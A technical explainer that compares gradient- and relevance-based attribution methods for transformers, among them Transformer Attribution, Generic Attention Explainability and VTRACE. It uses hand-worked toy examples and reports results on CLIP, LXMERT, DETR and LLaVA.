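*Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (Song, Cui and colleagues, 2024) later combined this formula with the work on heads. Its method propagates relevance only through heads that track a grammatical relation or a fixed relative position, then multiplies by gradients, clamps and combines the layers in the same way.

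### Where the negative values go

Transformer Attribution discards negative values at two points. First, at every layer with learned weights, the pair rule in LRP gives no relevance to inputs that lowered a neuron's value. Skip connections and matrix products can create negative relevance again, and gradients can also be negative, so the product ∇A ⊙ Rᴬ has entries of both signs. The clamp then sets the negative entries to zero.

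It matters that the clamp comes before the average over heads. The formula in the 2020 paper is ambiguous, since its plus sign stands outside the averaging symbol. In their 2021 paper, Chefer and colleagues move it inside and say that they remove negative contributions before averaging, and the code that Hugging Face hosts does the same. Suppose that for one pair of tokens the product is +0.6 in one head and −0.6 in another. Clamping first gives

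(0.6 + 0) / 2 = 0.3

whereas averaging first gives 0. If the heads hold +0.2 and −0.6, the evidence against outweighs the evidence for, and averaging first gives −0.2. Clamping first still gives +0.1.

Chefer and colleagues justify the clamp by arguing that rollout doesn't separate support for a decision from opposition to it, so a token can get a high score from contributions that should have cancelled out. They are right about this fault, since rollout gave the opposing word N the same score as P in the four-token model. But the clamp deletes opposing evidence instead of subtracting it. In the example with +0.6 and −0.6, the two heads should cancel, but the token keeps a score of 0.3. Some LRP rules for transformers do retain the sign, including those of *AttnLRP* (2024).

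### The four tokens again

The small model shows how these steps interact. Relevance starts at 1 on the final number at [CLS]. That number came entirely from attention, which added +1 from P and −0.5 from S. The product rule gives the corresponding attention weights 2 and −1, and normalisation halves these to 1 and −0.5. The gradient with respect to each weight is the value it multiplies, which is 2 for P and −1 for S. Gradient times relevance is therefore

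P: 2 × 1 = 2, S: −1 × −0.5 = 0.5

Both products are positive, so the clamp doesn't change them. S carried the evidence against the caption, but it gets a positive score because its gradient and relevance are both negative.

In layer 1, only the attention weight from S to N has any relevance. The relevance of −0.5 at S came through attention, while the +1 at P came through P's skip connection. Normalisation turns the −0.5 into about +0.17, and the attention weight gets half of that, about 0.08. The weight's gradient is −0.5, so the product of gradient and relevance is about −0.04, which the clamp sets to 0. Layer 1's matrix is then the identity, so the map is the layer 2 row.

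| Token | True contribution | Rollout | Transformer Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (patch) | +1.0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| N (mismatching word) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| S (separator) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The scales differ, so values can be compared only within a column. Transformer Attribution clearly ranks P first, which rollout could not do. But it makes N, the only token that lowered the score, look irrelevant, and it ranks S second even though S contributed nothing of its own.

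The clamp therefore removes any entry whose gradient and relevance have opposite signs. When the relevance is positive and the gradient negative, this works as Chefer and colleagues intend. When both are negative, the clamp keeps the entry and opposing evidence counts as support. A trained model, unlike this one, has token vectors and many layers with learned weights. There, the pair rule removes much of the negative relevance before it reaches the attention matrices, but the skip connections and matrix products can still produce more.

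### Why the map depends on the class

With the positive-only rule, LRP alone gives nearly the same map for each class, even though relevance starts at the chosen logit. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) made two such maps of one photograph with VGG-16, an image classifier without attention, one for "Persian cat" and one for "King Charles Spaniel". With both maps scaled from 0 to 1, the absolute difference between them was 0.000371.

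The cause is similar to the one that makes deep rollouts uniform. Each step of the positive-only rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. Sixt and colleagues prove that, under fairly general conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a rank-one matrix, which maps every vector to a multiple of the same vector. The class enters only through the starting vector, so by the time relevance reaches the pixels, the class can change little except the map's overall scale, which normalisation removes. Among the backpropagation rules they tested on 200 images, only DeepLIFT avoided this convergence. DeepLIFT tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets each contribute to the other, and when Sixt and colleagues removed that exchange, it converged too. The setting α = 2, β = 1 also converged in their tests, so allowing some negative relevance does not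 always prevent the problem.

Even so, a map can look convincing. In *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) studied a network with one wide hidden layer and random weights. They proved that rules which filter out negative terms, including the positive-only rule, return approximately the input image, so a heatmap can show the outline of a cat even if the network has learned nothing about cats. This happens because a neuron is active only if its weight vector points within 90 degrees of the image vector. Without negative terms to offset these weight vectors, their sum points along the image.

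Chefer and colleagues found the same insensitivity in transformers, where the LRP variants they tried gave nearly the same map for every class. Their own method also multiplies matrices without negative entries, but each layer's matrix includes the gradient of the chosen logit, so choosing another class changes every matrix in the product, not only the starting vector. If increasing an attention weight raises the "cat" logit and lowers the "dog" logit, its gradients for the two classes have opposite signs. Where its relevance is positive, the clamp keeps it in the cat map and removes it from the dog map.

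For text, Chefer and colleagues made one map for each sentiment in film reviews. BERT's tokenizer splits "joyless" into "joy" and "less", and the two pieces supported opposite sentiments.

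## Propagation rules for image and text tokens together

Transformer Attribution has rules only for self-attention, where queries, keys and values all come from the same sequence of tokens. Many models that read images and text also use co-attention, in which text tokens receive information from image tokens or vice versa. In 2021 Chefer and colleagues published Generic Attention Explainability (GAE), a simpler method that handles both. GAE replaces LRP with a record of how much each token has received from every other token, which it updates at each attention layer.

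### One matrix per layer

The procedure begins with an ordinary forward pass that stores every head's attention matrix A. The user then picks a target score, such as the logit of the answer "yes", and a backward pass gives the gradient ∇A of that score with respect to every stored weight. For each layer, GAE reduces the heads to one matrix:

Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

Transformer Attribution has the relevance Rᴬ where this formula has A.

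The gradient for the attention weight from token i to token j is the dot product of j's value vector with the gradient of the target score at i's output. It therefore reflects both what the value vector contains and what the later layers do with it, which rollout ignores. Multiplying this gradient by the attention weight estimates how much i's attention to j in this head contributed to the target score. In the four-token model, [CLS] attends to P with a weight of 0.5 and the gradient is 2 (the number P holds), so the product is 1, which is P's true contribution.

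Attention weights are never negative, so each product has the same sign as its gradient, and the clamp removes exactly the entries with negative gradients. In Transformer Attribution, two negative factors could multiply into a positive score, which cannot happen here.

As in Transformer Attribution, GAE clamps before averaging over heads, but software does not always follow this order. InterpretDL, an open-source library of explanation methods, has three versions of GAE. The image-text version multiplies attention by its gradient and clamps the result within each head, as the formula requires. The text-only and image-only versions average the attention and the gradients over the heads before multiplying them. Suppose two heads have attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2 and gradients of +1 and −1. The formula gives (0.8 + 0)/2 = 0.4, while averaging first gives 0.5 × 0 = 0. The text-only version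 also skips the first 11 layers by default, which leaves only the last layer of a 12-layer model.

### A single sequence of tokens

In VisualBERT, all attention is self-attention over one joint sequence of text and image tokens, so GAE needs only one map, R, with a row and a column for every token. Entry (i, j) records how much the vector at position i depends on input token j. Before the first layer each position holds only its own token, so R starts as the identity matrix. At each layer, from the input upwards, it changes as follows:

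R ← R + ĀR

In the update R + ĀR, the first term represents the skip connection, which preserves what each position already held. The second term adds a share of row k to row i when position i attends to position k, because position k may already contain a mixture of other tokens. The update multiplies R by I + Ā, so it is a rollout with gradient-weighted matrices. After the last layer, the [CLS] row has one score for each word piece and each piece of the image.

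In layer 1 of the four-token model, the only attention weight that carries a non-zero value is the one from S to N, which is 1. Its gradient is 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5, because N holds −1 and half of S's value goes to [CLS]. The clamp sets the product of the weight and its gradient to 0, so R stays the identity.

In layer 2, [CLS] attends to P and S:

P: 0.5 × 2 = 1, S: 0.5 × (−1) = −0.5, which the clamp sets to 0

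The [CLS] row becomes

(1, 0, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 0, 0) = (1, 1, 0, 0)

P gets 1.0, and N and S get 0. The 1 for [CLS] comes from the identity matrix and doesn't belong in the heatmap. This result is better than Transformer Attribution's, which gave S a false relevance of 0.5. But the map shows the same zero for S, which contributed nothing, and N, which lowered the score by 0.5.

P's score equals its true contribution here, but only because P's route to [CLS] uses a single attention weight. Suppose N held +1 instead of −1, so that nothing opposed the score. The true contributions would be +1 for P, +0.5 for N and 0 for S. Both attention weights on N's route would now have a product of 0.5, and the rule gives

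P: 1, N: 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, S: 0.5

N's score is too low because the gradient in layer 1 already includes the weight from layer 2, and the rule then multiplies by that weight again. S gets 0.5 because the identity matrix assigns everything at S's position to S, although all of it came from N. GAE's scores therefore don't measure how much each token contributed to the target score, even when every contribution is positive, and here they also rank S and N in the wrong order.

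### Four maps for two sequences

Models with co-attention keep text and image tokens in separate sequences. GAE then uses four maps, with t for text and i for image:

| Map | One row per | One column per | Starts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rᵗᵗ | text token | text token | identity |
| Rⁱⁱ | image token | image token | identity |
| Rᵗⁱ | text token | image token | zeros |
| Rⁱᵗ | image token | text token | zeros |

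The last two start at zero because neither sequence holds anything from the other until the first co-attention layer.

A self-attention layer over the text changes both maps that have text rows:

Rᵗᵗ ← Rᵗᵗ + ĀRᵗᵗ

Rᵗⁱ ← Rᵗⁱ + ĀRᵗⁱ

The second update accounts for image information that a word may have received in an earlier co-attention layer. If [CLS] now attends to that word, it receives some of that information too.

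When text attends to the image, Ā has a row for each text token and a column for each image token. Image positions may already hold information about the text, some of which now returns to the text:

Rᵗᵗ ← Rᵗᵗ + ĀRⁱᵗ

In the first co-attention layer Rⁱᵗ is still zero, so this update does nothing.

These three updates are the single-sequence rule in pieces. Anyone can check this by putting the four maps together into one large R and writing Ā with zeros wherever a layer makes no connection. The same exercise gives Rᵗⁱ + ĀRⁱⁱ for the remaining map, since the text takes from image positions whose mixtures are in Rⁱⁱ. GAE has something more complicated:

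Rᵗⁱ ← Rᵗⁱ + (R̄ᵗᵗ)ᵀ Ā R̄ⁱⁱ

The superscript T denotes the transpose, which swaps rows and columns, and the bars denote normalised maps. For image tokens that attend to text, t and i change places in both co-attention rules.

Chefer and colleagues normalise Rᵗᵗ because the gradients in Ā are usually small, which leaves Rᵗᵗ close to the identity even after several layers, as if the words had barely mixed. To give equal weight to a token's own content and the content it took from others, they subtract the identity, divide each row of the remainder by its sum, and add the identity back. Each row then sums to 2, with 1 from the token itself and 1 from self-attention.

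### One co-attention step by hand

Take two text tokens, [CLS] and a word, and two image patches. Each sequence passes through one self-attention layer, and then the text attends to the image. The three Ā matrices are:

| Layer | First row | Second row |
|---|---|---|
| Text self-attention | (0.1, 0.1) | (0, 0.1) |
| Image self-attention | (0.02, 0.02) | (0, 0.02) |
| Text attends to image | (0.3, 0) | (0, 0.1) |

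In the first and last of these layers, the first row is for [CLS] and the second is for the word. [CLS] has received some information from the word. In co-attention, [CLS] attends only to patch 1, and the word attends only to patch 2.

After self-attention, Rᵗᵗ has the rows (1.1, 0.1) and (0, 1.1). Subtracting the identity leaves (0.1, 0.1) and (0, 0.1), with sums of 0.2 and 0.1. Dividing by these gives (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), and adding the identity gives

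R̄ᵗᵗ = [[1.5, 0.5], [0, 2]]

The image map goes through the same steps. Its remainder has the rows (0.02, 0.02) and (0, 0.02), and the division again turns them into (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1). Normalisation therefore makes R̄ⁱⁱ identical to R̄ᵗᵗ, although the text values were five times as large.

Next comes the product of Ā and R̄ⁱⁱ:

[[0.3, 0], [0, 0.1]] × [[1.5, 0.5], [0, 2]] = [[0.45, 0.15], [0, 0.2]]

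Multiplying on the left by the transpose of R̄ᵗᵗ, which is [[1.5, 0], [0.5, 2]], gives

Rᵗⁱ = [[0.675, 0.225], [0.225, 0.475]]

The [CLS] row is (0.675, 0.225), so patch 2 has a quarter of the total. Without normalisation, the row would be about (0.337, 0.007), and patch 2 would have 2%. Patch 1 received only a little from patch 2, but after normalisation that small amount counts as a quarter of what patch 1 holds.

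The division also fails for a row of zeros. Layer 1 of the four-token model produces such rows, because the clamp sets every entry in them to zero. Code that uses the formula needs a special case, and the sensible choice is to leave the row at zero. The result still jumps near zero, because a row that sums to one millionth is scaled up to sum to 1.

### Reading the maps of LXMERT and DETR

LXMERT answers questions about photographs. Its image tokens are 36 regions picked out by an object detector, and its [CLS] token is the first text token. *Generic Interpretation Approach for Transformer Models Incorporating Heterogenous Attention Structures* (Cui, Fan and Chen, 2026) describes a model in which the text first passes through nine layers of its own and the image through five, and both then pass through five cross-modality layers. Each cross-modality layer applies co-attention in both directions,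 then self-attention within each sequence.

Only Rᵗᵗ and Rⁱⁱ change in the layers that process text and image tokens separately. Each cross-modality layer then requires the co-attention rules in both directions, followed by the self-attention rules. If the two directions run in parallel, both updates should start from the maps from before the layer, because neither direction's attention uses the other's output.

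At the end, the first row of Rᵗᵗ, the [CLS] row, contains the scores for the words, and the first row of Rᵗⁱ contains the scores for the image regions. Comparing a word's score with a region's is risky because the two rows are computed by different rules. In the worked example, the word scores 0.1 and patch 1 scores 0.675, but the patch's score includes two rounds of normalisation and the word's includes none. Chefer and colleagues test the two kinds of score separately.

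DETR finds the objects in an image and has no text input. Its six encoder layers process the image with self-attention. Its six decoder layers process object queries, which are learned vectors that can each become one detection. The queries attend to each other and then to the encoder's output. GAE needs Rᵉᵉ, Rᵈᵈ and Rᵈᵉ, where e stands for encoder and d for decoder. The encoder never attends to the queries, so GAE does not need Rᵉᵈ or the rule that returns information through it. Row j of Rᵈᵉ is the relevance map for detection j.

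| Model | Attention | Maps | Row to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT | self-attention over one joint sequence | one R | [CLS], for words and image together |
| LXMERT | self-attention and co-attention both ways | Rᵗᵗ, Rⁱⁱ, Rᵗⁱ, Rⁱᵗ | [CLS] in Rᵗᵗ for words, in Rᵗⁱ for image regions |
| DETR | encoder-decoder | Rᵉᵉ, Rᵈᵈ, Rᵈᵉ | query j in Rᵈᵉ |

### Problems with the co-attention rule

Chefer and colleagues justify the two extra factors in the rule for Rᵗⁱ by noting that the tokens within each sequence have already mixed. This is right for the image, because the value vectors come from image positions that hold mixtures. It is harder to see why mixing within the text should matter, because the text supplies only the queries. These determine how much is taken from each image position, but the content of the text positions does not pass through the co-attention.

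The transpose also changes what the rows represent. Row m of Rᵗᵗ lists the input tokens that have gone into position m, while column m, which the transpose turns into a row, lists the positions that hold some of input token m. The product (R̄ᵗᵗ)ᵀ Ā R̄ⁱⁱ therefore connects input words with input patches, and its rows no longer stand for positions. *Generic Attention-model Explainability by Weighted Relevance Accumulation* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses a product of the same form to show which words interact with which patches, and it suits that purpose. GAE, however, adds the product to a map whose rows it treats as positions at the next self-attention layer.

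The worked example contains an error of this kind. The word attended only to patch 2, and patch 2 contained information only from itself, so nothing from patch 1 reached the word's position. Yet the word's row in Rᵗⁱ is (0.225, 0.475). The 0.225 for patch 1 appears because [CLS] contained some information from the word and attended to patch 1. If [CLS] attended to the word in a further text self-attention layer, part of that 0.225 would pass to [CLS]'s row.

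Dropping the transpose changes the [CLS] row from (0.675, 0.225) to (0.675, 0.325). The extra 0.1 for patch 2 comes through the word, which attended to patch 2. But [CLS] attended to the word before the word attended to the image, so the version without the transpose gets the order wrong. The transpose is probably not a misprint, since it appears in both the preprint and the published paper, and Huang and colleagues repeat it when they describe GAE. It is still worth checking which form each implementation uses before comparing their maps.

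Cui and colleagues would remove the normalisation and the text factor altogether, which leaves the rule that the single-sequence case suggests:

Rᵗⁱ ← Rᵗⁱ + ĀRⁱⁱ

In the worked example, this gives (0.306, 0.006) for [CLS]. They argue that GAE's extra steps mostly add noise, and their DETR images are consistent with that. When GAE explains the detection of one cat, its map also faintly highlights a second cat. When it explains the detection of an oven, its map also highlights a pizza, which their own maps leave out.

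The numerical results are less clear. Chefer and colleagues turned DETR's maps into object masks for 5,000 photographs and compared the masks with the true outlines. They set the cut-off for each mask with Otsu's method, a standard way to separate the bright and dark parts of an image. Cui and colleagues repeated this and then tried a cut-off at 0.3 times Otsu's. The table shows average precision, for which 100 is perfect.

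| Rule | Otsu's cut-off | 0.3 × Otsu's cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| GAE | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| Cui and colleagues' rule | 11.6 | 8.9 |
| The same rule with normalisation added | 13.2 | 7.3 |

Adding normalisation to the simpler rule reproduces GAE's results almost exactly, so the text factor and its transpose make little difference on DETR. Whether normalisation helps depends on the cut-off. Cui and colleagues prefer the lower cut-off because its masks look more like the heatmaps, and they conclude that Otsu's method favours noise. They may be right, but the lower cut-off made both methods worse, and GAE's best result is still higher than theirs. The comparison also assumes that a good map fills the outline of the object. A detector might recognise a cat by its head, or an oven partly by the kitchen around it, and a faithful map would score badly.

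Chefer and colleagues' ablations fit this reading. Without normalisation, GAE scored 11.7 on DETR, and also removing both self-attention maps from the rule, leaving Rᵈᵉ + Ā, only lowered the score to 11.5. The self-attention maps are so close to the identity that they have little influence unless they are normalised. For LXMERT, removing normalisation made one image test slightly worse and the other slightly better. The rule does need the term for the skip connection, since the DETR score fell to 0.1 when each update replaced the old map instead of adding to it.

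### What GAE gained by dropping LRP

LRP needs a custom version of every layer, because each operation must pass relevance backwards. GAE needs only a few hooks, small functions that copy the attention weights and their gradients while the model runs. Standard automatic differentiation handles everything else, including layer normalisation, GELU and the feed-forward networks. A new architecture therefore needs no new code for these parts, as long as its attention weights are accessible.

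The simplification seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. The two methods gave similar results on VisualBERT, where they differ only in whether they use A or Rᴬ. For LXMERT, Chefer and colleagues also put LRP back into GAE while keeping the new co-attention rules. No token-removal result changed by as much as one point, and they recommend leaving LRP out.

GAE also avoids LRP's numerical problems at skip connections, so it doesn't need the normalisation step that could flip the sign of a whole branch. But it doesn't divide a fixed total among the inputs. Multiplying the gradient by the attention gives a sound local estimate for one layer, but multiplying these estimates across layers has no comparable justification, as the version of the four-token model with N at +1 showed.

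### Weighting the skip connection

In R + ĀR, the old map always has a weight of 1, however much the layer's attention changed the tokens. Huang and colleagues replace this with two weights that add up to 1:

R ← αR + βĀR, with β = 1 − α

Here α is the weight of the skip connection and β is the weight of attention. The method also divides each row of Ā by its sum, so each row of R still sums to 1 and its entries are shares of that total. With α = β = 0.5, this would be the half-and-half rollout with gradient-weighted heads.

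To find α, they apply gradient × input to the two things that the skip connection adds together. Let Y be the token vectors before attention and Y′ the output of attention. For every entry of these vectors, they multiply the value by the gradient of the target score and clamp the result. The skip connection's share at that entry is

(∇Y ⊙ Y)⁺ / ((∇Y ⊙ Y)⁺ + (∇Y′ ⊙ Y′)⁺)

and α is the average share over all entries of all tokens. If the two products at an entry are 3 and 1, the share is 0.75. Huang and colleagues print the formula a second time, for models with two modalities, without the clamp. That version is hazardous, because products of 3 and −2 would give a share of 3/(3 − 2) = 3 and push β below zero.

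For two sequences they keep a single large R. When text attends to the image, they treat every image token as if it attended to itself with a weight of 1. Its row then becomes α times itself plus β times itself, and doesn't change. The text rows follow

Rᵗⁱ ← αRᵗⁱ + βĀRⁱⁱ

so this method has neither the transpose nor the text factor. Apart from the weights and the scaling of Ā, it is the rule that Cui and colleagues proposed three years later.

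In the worked example, row scaling again erases the difference in size between text and image attention, but the α weights can restore it. If α is 0.5 in both the image self-attention layer and the co-attention layer, the [CLS] row of Rᵗⁱ is (0.375, 0.125), and patch 2 has a quarter of the total, as in GAE. If α is 0.9 in both, the row is (0.095, 0.005), and patch 2 has only 5%. However, all tokens in a layer share the same α, even if attention changed some completely and others barely at all.

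Huang and colleagues tested the method on question answering with two models that they built on CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions. One model joins text and image tokens in a single sequence, and the other uses co-attention. On the single-sequence model, removing words in the order of their scores gave better results with the computed weights than with α = β = 0.5. This supports adaptive weights over equal ones, but they made the comparison only for text. They report that the method does better than GAE on text, but for images they report only that it beats rollout. The method takes longer to compute than GAE because it needs gradients for the token vectors at every layer as well as for the attention weights.

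## Running the method on CLIP and on models that write text

GAE's rules specify how to combine the layers, but the user must still choose which score to differentiate and which row of the relevance map to read. For an image classifier, the usual choices are the class logit and the [CLS] row. CLIP has no class logit, and a model that writes text produces a new set of logits for every word.

### CLIP

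CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, with no attention between them. Each encoder reduces its input to one vector, and the similarity score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, times a learned constant. In *No Token Left Behind*, Paiss, Chefer and Wolf (2022) use this similarity as the target score. One backward pass computes gradients in both encoders, and GAE's single-sequence rule then builds a separate map for each.

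The relevance scores for the image come from the [CLS] row, and those for the caption come from the end-of-text token's row. CLIP's text encoder has a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Only the last token can draw on the whole caption, so CLIP takes the caption's vector from there. The first row of the text map would be useless because the start-of-text token can't attend to any of the words. Ma, Xie and colleagues (2023) read the same two rows in *Understanding the Multi-modal Prompts of the Pre-trained Vision-Language Model*.

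A code walk-through, also titled *Generic Attention-model Explainability*, compares one image with three captions. "A bald man" scores 22.7, "a rocket in space" 16.1 and "a man" 23.4, and softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.33, 0.0004 and 0.67. The code differentiates the score for "a bald man". Each attention matrix has 50 rows and 50 columns, one for [CLS] and one for each of the 49 patches. After GAE's updates, the 49 patch scores in the [CLS] row form a 7 by 7 heatmap.

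That heatmap shows support for "a bald man", much of which probably supports "a man" too. A better way to find what favours one caption over the other is to differentiate the log probability of "a bald man". Its gradient is the gradient of the "bald man" score minus the gradient of the "man" score, all multiplied by 0.67, so evidence common to both captions cancels before the clamp.

The learned constant that multiplies CLIP's score also affects the map, although it shouldn't. In the four-token model with N at +1, GAE gave P 1, N 0.25 and S 0.5. Multiplying the target score by 10 makes every gradient ten times as large. P and S are one attention step from [CLS], so their scores rise to 10 and 5. N is two steps away, so its score is a product of two gradients and rises a hundredfold to 25, overtaking P. The true contributions all grow tenfold and keep their order. The effect may be small in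 a real model, where gradients are usually small, but the maps for the plain cosine and the scaled score can differ.

When CLIP splits a word into several tokens, Paiss and colleagues give the word the highest relevance score among its tokens. Across matched image-caption pairs from the MSCOCO dataset, nouns had much higher relevance than adjectives or prepositions. They conclude that CLIP's score depends more on which objects are present than on their attributes or positions. This would explain why image generators guided by CLIP often put objects in the wrong place.

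High relevance for the important word is not a reliable sign of a good prediction. Paiss and colleagues trained CLIP prompts, which are learned vectors placed around a class name, using one image per class. When they also rewarded high relevance for the correct class name, one model's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 54.5% to 58.1%, about the same as with a handwritten prompt (58.2%). Ma and colleagues also improved accuracy by training prompts, but in pet photographs that CLIP classified correctly only with the trained prompts, the relevance of the class name fell and the learned vectors had high relevance.

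### One generated word at a time

Many models that write about images put the image tokens, the prompt and the answer so far into a single sequence, then add one token at each step. The target score is the logit of the token to be explained, so explaining a full answer takes one backward pass per token.

The map for a generated token is the row for the position that predicts it. Suppose the sequence ends in "the shirt is" and the model adds "yellow". The logit for "yellow" is computed from the vector at "is", so the map is the row for "is". Once "yellow" is added to the sequence, it gets its own row, but the causal mask prevents that position from affecting an earlier prediction, so every gradient in the row is zero and the row shows only "yellow" itself. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) describes the map for output token t as row t, which is correct if t refers to the position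 that produces the token.

The row gives scores for the image tokens as they enter the language model. By then, the vision encoder has mixed information from different patches. To trace the scores back to the patches, one can continue the backward pass into the encoder, build the encoder's relevance map, and multiply the image part of the row by that map.

*GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) combines the maps of all the words in an answer. For the image heatmap, it weights each word by its probability times its average relevance to the prompt. In one example, the model listed noodles among the foods in a photograph that had no noodles. The map for "noodles" still highlighted part of the photograph, but the word had a low weight because the model gave it a low probability. Giving such words low weights makes the combined heatmap cleaner, but anyone looking for invented details should check the maps of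 individual words.

### LVLM-Interpret

*LVLM-Interpret* (Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues, 2024) is an interactive tool that applies these steps to models such as LLaVA. The user uploads an image, asks a question and selects words in the answer. The tool shows raw attention, a relevance map for each selected word, and a graph of the image tokens that might change the word if masked. The relevance maps use GAE's approach, carried back through both the language model and the vision encoder.

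The case study uses LLaVA-v1.5-7b and images from MMVP, a benchmark of pictures that are hard for such models. Here Ben Melech Stan and colleagues traced relevance only to the input of the language model, because LLaVA's training had left the vision encoder unchanged. When asked about a picture of a garbage truck, the model answered that the truck's door was open or closed depending on how they phrased the question. For the words "open" and "closed", the text tokens had more relevance than the image tokens.

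Ben Melech Stan and colleagues also tested a picture of a man in a yellow shirt. The model answered "yellow" however they phrased the question, and its answer changed correctly when they recoloured the shirt purple or green. This time the image tokens had more relevance. The researchers conclude that the model is easier to manipulate when relevance lies mostly in the text.

Changing the questions and pictures gave good evidence, even without the relevance scores, that the truck answer followed the wording and the shirt answer followed the image. The scores are consistent with this, but two examples are too few to show that they predict it in general. Low image relevance can also have other causes. For example, the patches showing the door may have lowered the logit of the wrong answer, and the clamp would then have hidden their effect.

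GAE may also rank image tokens too low. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that existing methods tend to do this when they rank image and text tokens together. In one example, a model correctly counted two dogs, but two of these methods put no image patch among their top ten tokens. Many of the top ten were answer letters, punctuation and words from the question. Neither method was GAE, but GAE has no step that would prevent this.

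To correct the balance, Yuan and colleagues measure how far the log-probability of the response falls when they mask all the image tokens, all the text tokens, or both. Suppose it falls by 2, 3 and 6 respectively. Masking both lowers it by 1 more than the two separate drops combined, and splitting this 1 equally gives the image 2.5 and the text 3.5. They then rescale the image scores so that the image has 2.5/6, or 42%, of the total.

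### Positions that collect too much relevance

A causal mask gives some positions more relevance even when attention is spread evenly over the tokens it allows. For example, if three tokens attend this way in every layer, then after 12 layers of half-and-half rollout, the third token's row gives 94% of the weight to the first token, 5% to the second and 1% to the third. The first token ranks highest only because every other token can attend to it.

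In *ATMAN*, Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) tried rollout on MAGMA, a trained text generator with 6 billion parameters that also takes images as input. The maps had large false peaks at the last two image patches. Deiseroth and colleagues suspect that the causal mask produces these peaks, but they did not test this. Their explanation is plausible because, under the mask, only the last patches can collect information from the whole image.

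They gave MAGMA 27,871 photographs from the OpenImages dataset with the prompt "This is a picture of" and used the name of an object in each photograph as the target. They then compared each relevance map with the object's outline. Precision is the share of the map's total score that falls inside the outline. Recall is the average score inside the outline as a percentage of the highest score anywhere in the map.

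| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 43.6 | 1.3 |
| Transformer Attribution | 58.3 | 11.7 |
| AtMan | 65.5 | 13.7 |

The paper's main results give AtMan's recall as 15.7, but 13.7 is the figure it sets against rollout's.

The objects covered 56% of the image on average, so a flat map would have a precision of about 56. Rollout scored below this, Transformer Attribution only slightly above it, and AtMan about 10 points above it. A flat map would also have a recall of 100, so low recall mainly reflects tall peaks. Rollout's recall of 1.3 means that a typical patch inside the object had about 1% of the highest score, which is consistent with the false peaks.

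Rollout may have done badly partly because of how Deiseroth and colleagues adapted it. They added the target word to the prompt and used the rows for the word's own positions instead of the row for the position that predicted it. The 2023 result therefore applies to one version of rollout on one model.

AtMan, their own method, needs no gradients. For each input token, it multiplies that token's attention scores before softmax by 0.1 in every head and layer, then measures how much the model's loss on the target word rises. For images it also suppresses similar tokens, because removing one patch of a panda matters little if the others remain. The loss can also fall, so AtMan can give a token a negative score. But multiplying by 0.1 weakens attention only when the score before softmax is positive. A score of −5 becomes −0.5, which strengthens attention to the token.

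Ma and colleagues found that in every layer of CLIP's text encoder, the end-of-text token gives most of its attention to the start-of-text token. The causal mask prevents the start token from receiving information from the caption, so it contributes the same information for every caption. In a text heatmap, its score can be so high that the words look irrelevant by comparison. Leaving out these special tokens before scaling makes the words visible again, but it also hides how much of the score comes from the start token.

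GAE also has trouble with deep models. Shen ran it on the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL and compared the maps with where people looked when answering the same questions. With all layers, the rank correlation was −0.15, which Shen attributes to noise from early layers. With only the last 12 layers, it was 0.17. Shen's own method, which gives later layers more weight, reached 0.25.

Agreement with where people look is only indirect evidence that a map is right. When asked what kind of tennis court a picture showed, people looked at the player, while the map highlighted the clay and the lines, and the model answered correctly. Shen also tested the maps more directly by removing image patches in the order each map ranked them. The model's confidence fell faster with the 12-layer map than with the full one once at least 15% of the patches were gone.

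### Memory and access

Attention matrices grow with the square of the sequence length. For 3,000 tokens, a model with 32 layers of 32 heads produces 9.2 billion attention weights. At two bytes each, they take about 18 GB, and their gradients take as much again. Deiseroth and colleagues found that Transformer Attribution needed more than twice the memory of an ordinary forward pass. Even after they reduced its memory use, it could not explain a 34-billion-parameter model within 80 GB, as AtMan could. However, AtMan took about ten times as much computing time as Transformer Attribution took on smaller models.

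To compute only one row of the map, a program can start with that row of the identity matrix, r, and apply r ← r + rĀ from the last layer to the first. This saves some memory because the backward pass reaches the layers in the same order, so the program can discard each layer's gradient as soon as it has used it.

Another obstacle is FlashAttention, a widely used method that speeds up attention by computing it in small blocks. It never stores the full attention matrix, so GAE's hooks cannot copy it. In *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, Kang, Han and colleagues (2026) use ordinary attention where they need the weights and FlashAttention elsewhere.

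Users of closed commercial models usually can't see the attention weights or gradients, which rules out both rollout and GAE. ReAGent is an alternative that repeatedly replaces input tokens and measures how the model's next-token prediction changes. It needs only forward passes, but it must have access to the model's probabilities, which not every service provides. It also did poorly in a comparison by Yuan and colleagues, who restored tokens to a masked input in the order each method ranked them and measured how quickly the original response became likely again. On MMStar, a set of questions about images, ReAGent scored 0.37 and rollout scored 0.50, where higher is better.

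### Attribution during long reasoning

Many current models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, which makes it harder to trace the answer back to the image. The model may write "badge" because of something in the picture, but the word then re-enters the network as an ordinary input token. The attention weights don't show why the model wrote that word, so a map for the final answer may assign relevance to "badge" instead of to the patches that led to it.

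Yuan and colleagues address this with VTRACE, which first scores the direct contribution of every token to every later one. With these scores in a matrix W, scaled so that its largest entry is 1, VTRACE adds up chains of every length:

γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I

The number γ sets how much weight longer chains get. In one picture of a police officer, the officer's cap ranked 164th of 176 patches by direct contribution, 51st by the strongest chain alone, and 2nd by all chains together.

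In the MMStar test, VTRACE scored 0.58 and the best of seven other methods scored 0.55. For sequences of about 3,000 tokens, VTRACE used 31 GB of memory, compared with 87 GB for AttnLRP, a version of LRP that keeps the sign of relevance. But VTRACE clamps the direct contributions, so its scores can't be negative either.

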